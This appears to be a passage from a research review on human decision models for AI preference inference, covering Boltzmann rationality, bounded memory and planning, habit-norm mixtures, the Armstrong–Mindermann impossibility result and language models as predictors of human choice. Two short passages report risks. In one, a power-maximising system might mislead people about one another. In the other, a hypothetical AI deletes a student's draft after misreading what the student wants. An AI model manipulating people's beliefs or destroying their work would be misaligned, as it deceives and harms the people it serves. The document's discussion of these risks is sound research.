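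The model was tested in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, and the simulated person earns a reward for reaching the arm of the T with a matching object. The reward is larger if they get there sooner. With a perfect memory, the person looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With θ = 0.4, they remember a single sighting after five steps only 8% of the time, so they stay to look several times. With θ = 0.7, they sometimes forget on the way and go back to check. With θ = 1, they guess without looking.

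A low β would also produce detours, but someone moving at random would be no more likely to return to the room just after forgetting what was in it than at any other time. An observer can often tell forgetting from randomness by seeing where the person turned back, but not from the length of the journey alone.

To estimate θ, the observer keeps many guesses about both the forgetting rate and what the person currently remembers. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was more likely. In simulations, the error in the estimate fell by 90% within 45 steps and averaged about 0.009 after 100 steps.

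The researchers then trained an assistant that could remind the simulated person of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, give them directions. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful people more reminders and directions, often just before the final turn. When θ was 0.9 or more, it mostly gave directions, because the person would probably forget a reminder at once. An assistant given only a low β would have no reason to choose reminders for one person and directions for another.

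All the people in these tests were simulated, and their memories worked exactly as the observer assumed. The observer also knew how the maze worked. The paper acknowledges that real memory is probably more complicated than a fixed chance of losing each sighting.

### Making good use of limited thought

These models all place the limit before the final choice, in how people search or what they remember. Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of the limited time and mental capacity they have. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a planning strategy by its expected reward minus the cost of the thinking:

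expected reward − c · N

where N is the number of planning operations and c is the cost of each. Suppose a quick plan takes two operations and earns 3 points on average, while a thorough one takes twenty and earns 5. If each operation costs 0.05 points, the thorough plan is better, at 4.0 points against 2.9. If time pressure raises the cost to 0.2, the quick plan is better, at 2.6 against 1.0. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that limited resources explain both why people make errors and why they can solve so many different problems efficiently.

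In the effort-based defence of the Boltzmann formula, by contrast, effort depends only on the final choice probabilities, so choosing the orange star 95% of the time takes the same effort whether the path to it is obvious or hidden among a hundred dead ends. If each planning operation takes effort, the harder maze requires more, so the person may sensibly settle for the blue star.

People seem to think longer when thinking is more useful. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed more than 12 million online games. They used a chess program to estimate how much better a move chosen by deep search would be than one chosen by shallow search. Players spent longer on positions where the difference was larger, and this relationship was stronger among better players. A model that gives each person one fixed planning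 depth would not capture this variation between positions.

Checking someone else's plan takes effort too. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a person who accepts or rejects an AI assistant's suggested edits, such as changes to computer code. The probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(gain − difficulty)))

where the difficulty of checking a suggestion grows with how much it would change. With β = 1, a person accepts an edit worth 2 points 82% of the time if its difficulty is 0.5, but only 8% of the time if its difficulty is 4.5. An assistant that ignored the difficulty would conclude from the low acceptance rate that the person disliked the larger edit. The researchers also show that the suggestions that reveal most about a person's difficulty in checking are ones the person will probably reject. They tested their planning method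 only in simulations.

Resource rationality has a similar problem, because if finding the best action is too hard, finding the best way to think about it may be too hard as well. One reply is that people don't have to find good strategies themselves, because evolution has already supplied them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolution's problem of finding these strategies is also intractable. People may still have strategies that work well in familiar situations, but a modeller who assumes that they use the best possible strategy is again assuming that they or evolution have solved a very hard problem.

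## What a richer human model has to represent

The Boltzmann model goes wrong in different ways in a kitchen, a market and a maze. A human model that dealt with all of them would have to represent six things:

- People have lasting habits and biases, so yesterday's choices help to predict today's.
- They act on beliefs about what others will do, and those beliefs may be wrong.
- They care about other people's outcomes and intentions, and they follow norms.
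- They choose some actions because of what an observer will learn from them.
- They plan only so far ahead, and they forget things.
- They change with experience and adapt to the people and machines around them.

Most models that improve on the Boltzmann formula add one or two of these six features. The Boltzmann policy distribution adds lasting habits, quantal level-k adds beliefs about others, and piKL combines search with typical human behaviour. Combining all six is harder, partly because each addition gives the modeller another way to explain the same action.

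### Personal, contextual and dynamic

Lindner and El-Assady (2022) similarly argue, in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, that models of people who give feedback to a learning machine have to be personal, contextual and dynamic.

A personal model accounts for differences in personality and knowledge. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly. A novice can't, but may still judge someone else's attempt well. A contextual model accounts for the setting and its norms. For example, a doctor might check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using an assistant on their phone. A dynamic model represents how people change during the interaction, as they learn how the machine behaves or lose energy and motivation.

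These three words describe how a human model should vary, but not what it should contain. The paper lists eighteen research questions and proposes no formula. It also acknowledges the main drawback, which is that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and more realistic models will probably make learning harder. For example, fitting a separate β for each of ten people, on five tasks, at four stages of practice would require 200 estimates instead of one, each from a two-hundredth of the data.

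### Habits, norms and fixed beliefs

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a formula for human behaviour that includes habits, norms and beliefs about others. They want AI systems to increase people's power, which they measure roughly by how many goals a person could reach. The system never infers which goal a person actually has, but to calculate what they could reach, it needs a model of how they would act for each possible goal.

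In this model, the probability of action a is

π(a) = ν · π₀(a) + (1 − ν) · B(a), where B(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a))

With probability ν, the person acts from habit and follows a default policy π₀, which also reflects social norms. Otherwise they make a Boltzmann choice based on Q(a), which is roughly their estimate of the chance of reaching the goal after action a, given a fixed belief about what other people will do. Since Q is based on a probability, its scale is fixed, so rescaling the rewards can no longer offset a change in β. However, the modeller has to treat every goal as equally important to the person.

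Suppose someone walking down a corridor wants to avoid bumping into people and believes that 90% of others keep right. Keeping right then works with probability 0.9, and keeping left with probability 0.1. With β = 3, the Boltzmann part of the model gives a 92% chance of keeping right. If the walker acts from habit half the time, and the habit is always to keep right, the total chance of keeping right is 96%. Now suppose the walker visits a country where 90% of people keep left, and knows it. The Boltzmann part falls to 8%, but the total is still 54% because the walker has kept the old habit.

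The formula resembles piKL, but piKL multiplies usual behaviour and Boltzmann choice, whereas Heitzig and Potham add them. In piKL, a large enough reward overrides almost any habit. With addition, the walker in the corridor would keep right at least half the time, even if that meant walking into a wall. A modeller can avoid this by letting ν depend on the situation, as Heitzig and Potham allow, but must then specify how ν varies.

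Game theorists more often assume that people's beliefs about each other are correct, as in a quantal response equilibrium. Heitzig and Potham reject this partly because people have limited information and reasoning ability. Equilibria also cause practical problems because a game can have several, and learning is unstable when each person's best policy keeps changing with everyone else's. If people's beliefs are held fixed, the system can calculate each person's behaviour separately before choosing its own. In a stag hunt, for example, it can make a single prediction about a hunter from what that hunter expects others to do, even when the game has three equilibria.

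Fixed beliefs about others don't always lead to a single answer, though, because people also have to predict their own later choices. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which one person can either earn a point and choose again, or earn nothing and stop for good. Continuing is better, but how much better depends on how well the person expects to choose later. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the equations have solutions in which the person continues 63%, 93% or almost 100% of the time.

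### Assumptions that make the machine behave well

Some of the model's assumptions are meant to influence the machine rather than describe people. The clearest example is the assumption that the person expects the machine to do the worst thing its past commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say this is "not for realism". The assumption gives the machine a reason to make commitments, because each one rules out some of the bad outcomes that the person would otherwise plan around.

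Suppose someone can fetch a cup themselves with a 60% chance of success, or ask a robot that succeeds 99% of the time. With β = 5, a person who trusts the robot asks it 88% of the time. If the robot has made no commitment, the model sets the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success to zero, and so predicts that they will ask only 5% of the time. That would be a very poor forecast for someone who has used the robot for a year, but it gives the robot a reason to promise to help.

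The Boltzmann part also affects how the machine behaves. If every option on a menu serves a different goal, a person with β = 2 does best with about six options in Heitzig and Potham's analysis, and one with β = 3 does best with about nineteen. Longer menus make mistakes more likely, so the machine avoids overwhelming people with options. This is sensible, but the exact numbers depend on the same assumption as the red and blue bus example, that every extra option draws choices away from the others, even if nobody would confuse them.

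The model is still incomplete as a description of people. A person's beliefs about others never change, even when those others keep acting differently than expected. The default policy can contain a habit, but the formula doesn't derive habits from a person's past actions. A goal could include a good outcome for someone else, but nothing in the formula makes people return kindness or resent an insult. Calculating Q also still requires solving the whole planning problem.

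Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the world had only one person in it, the test didn't involve beliefs about other people. The researchers call for tests with real people and several machines.

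A machine that models people's beliefs about each other could also manipulate those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham note that their system might mislead people about one another if the false beliefs would help those people reach more goals, for instance by convincing each neighbour that all the others are helping. They suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people expect of others and what those others are likely to do.

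### Other ways to describe what people want

Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Energy Equilibria*, describe preferences as a probability distribution over possible futures. Futures the person likes get high probability, and the person acts to bring what they expect to happen close to this distribution. In the simplest version, they minimise

Σ q(τ) · ln(q(τ)/p(τ))

where q(τ) is how likely the person thinks future τ is under their plan, and p(τ) is its probability in the preferred distribution. If p is proportional to exp(βU) and the person fully controls what happens, the best they can do is make q equal to p, which gives the Boltzmann formula again. The difference appears when their picture of the world is wrong. A commuter who believes that route B is closed has a mistaken q, and this is separate from what they want and from how carefully they choose.

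The players in *Free-Energy Equilibria* can have different levels of rationality and biased or incorrect models of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré develop a related model in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024), in which each player also holds beliefs about the others' internal states. They use it to study which equilibrium players move towards when a game has several, and find that the group as a whole doesn't necessarily minimise its free energy. Frameworks like these can represent beliefs and mistaken world models, but the modeller still has to find out what each person believes.

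Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to represent the reasons behind preferences as well. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, "evaluate, commensurate, then decide". First, the person judges each option separately by each value that matters to them, such as honesty or helpfulness. The person then weighs these judgments against each other, in a way that can depend on context. Finally, they choose an action based on the result, perhaps with limited planning.

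Suppose a commuter has promised a colleague a lift and also cares about speed and scenery. They might consider only the routes that pass the colleague's house, then compare those on speed and scenery. A reward function can approximate this by giving a kept promise a very large bonus, if the state records the promise. But if the commuter breaks the promise to take an injured stranger to hospital, the modeller has to change the bonus. In the three-stage model, the commuter still values promises as before but weighs them differently in an emergency.

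The second stage can also leave two options unranked. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a richer one without political freedom might find neither better. A Boltzmann model can give the two options equal value, but then making one slightly better must increase the probability of choosing it. If the options are hard to compare, a slightly higher salary in one country may still leave the person unable to rank them.

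This proposal represents norms and social motives most fully, because the evaluations can be complex. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, a person has to work out what someone else is trying to do. But the proposal describes the form of a model without specifying its parts, and each added value is one more thing an observer has to infer.

### The same behaviour fits different wants

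Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more basic objection to inferring what people want with a richer model. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and limits. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. If a commuter always takes route A, for instance, any of these could be true:

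- The commuter wants to take A and chooses well.
- The commuter wants to avoid A and always picks the worst route.
- The commuter wants nothing in particular and takes A regardless.

Most people would suggest a fourth explanation, perhaps that the commuter wants to get to work quickly but has fallen into a habit. All four explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, and would still fit it if the observer knew what the commuter would do in every possible situation. But the advice a navigation system should give depends on which one is true.

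Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three odd explanations need only the shortest behaviour program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest possible. Also counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem.

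They prove this for any reasonable programming language. They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity when β can be negative. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the odd ones, because a full account of human bias would need so much detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

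In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. To tell which she has, someone who knew Alice would look at how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting those hands also requires assumptions about how her wants lead to her actions.

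The argument doesn't affect prediction, because all the explanations predict the same actions. It also doesn't favour the Boltzmann model over richer ones. A modeller who uses the Boltzmann formula with a positive β gets an answer by assuming a particular planner, and the answer may be wrong if that assumption is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include a judgment about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone can't supply that judgment.

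### Learned biases, limited resources and other evidence

One response is to learn the planner from data, with a few weak assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasure might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night. An AI system that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

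Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. To this they added one of two further assumptions, either that the observer knows the reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, then worked backwards through it to find the unknown rewards. The simulated people moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and giving in to nearby temptations.

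Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the results much more than learning the bias helped, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact model that was slightly wrong about human rationality therefore did better. Better networks could change this, but they would still depend on the same assumptions.

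Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality as the missing constraint. A modeller could then expect mistakes that save effort and treat other mistakes as unlikely. Decisions people had thought about for longer would also count as better evidence of what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The limits alone wouldn't rule out the perverse commuter, because finding the worst route takes as much searching as finding the best. Ruling him out also requires assuming that people use their limited resources for their own benefit. This assumption is plausible but normative, so the suggestion works within the impossibility argument rather than refuting it. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the suggestion would be easy to apply. They also object that explaining human biases as good adaptations to an ancestral environment confuses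 people's goals with evolution's.

Laboratory tasks with known rewards can also help by showing which mistakes a person tends to make, as long as they make the same mistakes elsewhere. Knowing someone's bias can make their preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, while an optimist ignores the danger and heads for the preferred reward, showing the observer which one it is.

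### Language models as models of people

Instead of specifying habits, beliefs and norms one by one, a developer could ask a language model what people would do. Language models are trained on huge amounts of writing by and about people, and they don't need new data for each task.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested five language models from 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10, each answered by at least 15 people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of what people would choose correlated 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. For people's actual choices, the correlation was only 0.48. The best correlation between any model's predictions and people's choices was 0.64.

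The predictions also lacked noise. In a sample of 1,000 questions, models that reasoned first gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, as if everybody would choose alike. A Boltzmann model with a moderate β would at least have predicted that people differ. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions were less rational, but this was partly because it sometimes ignored the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

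In a second test, the models had to infer preferences from 47 decisions, in each of which someone chose one set of sweets over others. They ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People's ranking, in turn, had a correlation of 0.98 with a ranking calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula. When the choices were between electric shocks, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87.

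The Boltzmann model is much better at describing how people interpret simple choices than how they make risky ones. This helps explain how people agree about what others want despite the impossibility argument, since they seem to share an assumption about how wants lead to choices. It also suggests that people who want to be understood can expect a human observer to reason roughly this way. Liu and colleagues warn that the same assumption can make a language model seem more lifelike than it is, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are.

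Gambles and sweets involve no interaction, and newer models may do better, but similar evidence exists for social behaviour. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models were more inclined to cooperate than people, and that groups of them varied less than human groups. A developer simulating a neighbourhood with such models could underestimate both conflict and variety.

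### Training a language model on experiments

Further training on human choices is one way to correct these errors. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. It can make predictions for any experiment described in words. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical response, reports that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Although the response criticizes Centaur, it calls the collection of experiments valuable.

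Critics doubt that Centaur works as people do. Science (2025) reported their objections that it remembers far more digits and responds far faster than people can, and that its results may not generalise. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the possibility that it predicts choices without relying on the psychology that the experiments were meant to study. A developer who only needs predictions in similar experiments can ignore Centaur's superhuman memory and speed. But homes and busy junctions are not much like those experiments, so the doubts about generalisation matter more.

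Even a perfect version of Centaur would only predict what people do in each situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that knowing this isn't enough to work out what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models alone would be poor models of people, and propose using what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" inside a more structured model. Heitzig and Potham similarly think that systems based on language models already understand social norms.

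### Comparing the options

| Human model | Data needed | Use in new settings | Separating wants from errors | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann, fixed β | None, given a reward function | Easy, but unreliable where errors are systematic | Treats all errors as random | Solving the planning problem |
| Boltzmann, fitted β | Some choices with known rewards | β may differ between tasks | Draws weaker conclusions without explaining the errors | Calibration for each person and task |
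| Boltzmann policy distribution | Reward function, simulation and the person's recent actions | Needs new training for each task | Promising but untested | Training on many simulated policies |
| Quantal level-k | Choices in varied games | Good for one-off games between strangers | Possible with enough variety in payoffs or opponents | Choosing a realistic level 0 |
| Mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice | Habits, norms and beliefs | Depends on whether the norms carry over | Does not try to infer goals | Specifying every input |
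| Evaluate, commensurate, decide | Choices and evidence about values | Good in principle, because values carry over | Harder, with more to infer | Modelling each value |
| piKL | Recorded behaviour and a reward function | Best near the recorded behaviour | May mistake common wants for habits | Search at every step |
| Imitation | Many recordings of the task | Poor | Impossible without a planner | Collecting recordings |
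| Language model | None, or millions of choices for further training | Broad, but may expect too much rationality | Guesses much as people do | Hard to check |

Imitation suits settings with plenty of recordings, while a reward function helps more in new settings. A language model seems to offer wide coverage without new data, but a developer would still need human data to find out when its predictions are wrong.

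Laidlaw and Dragan hope that better predictions will bring better reward inference. This is often reasonable, but a model can also gain accuracy by adding explanations that the data can't tell apart. Suppose the observer who watched the commuter take route A still uses β = 1, but now allows a 30% chance that the commuter takes A out of habit, whatever they prefer. After one day on A, the observer is 62% confident that the commuter has a taste for scenery. This confidence rises to 66% after two days, falls to 62% after four (the plain Boltzmann model gave 98%), and is almost exactly 50% after twenty.

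The observer with the richer model ends up sure of the habit and knows nothing about the preference. That is better than false confidence, but a navigation system still has to recommend a route. Another month of the same observations wouldn't reveal the preference, but a temporary closure of route A might. Once the route reopened, a commuter who had taken it out of habit might well stay on the new route, while one who liked the scenery would probably go back.
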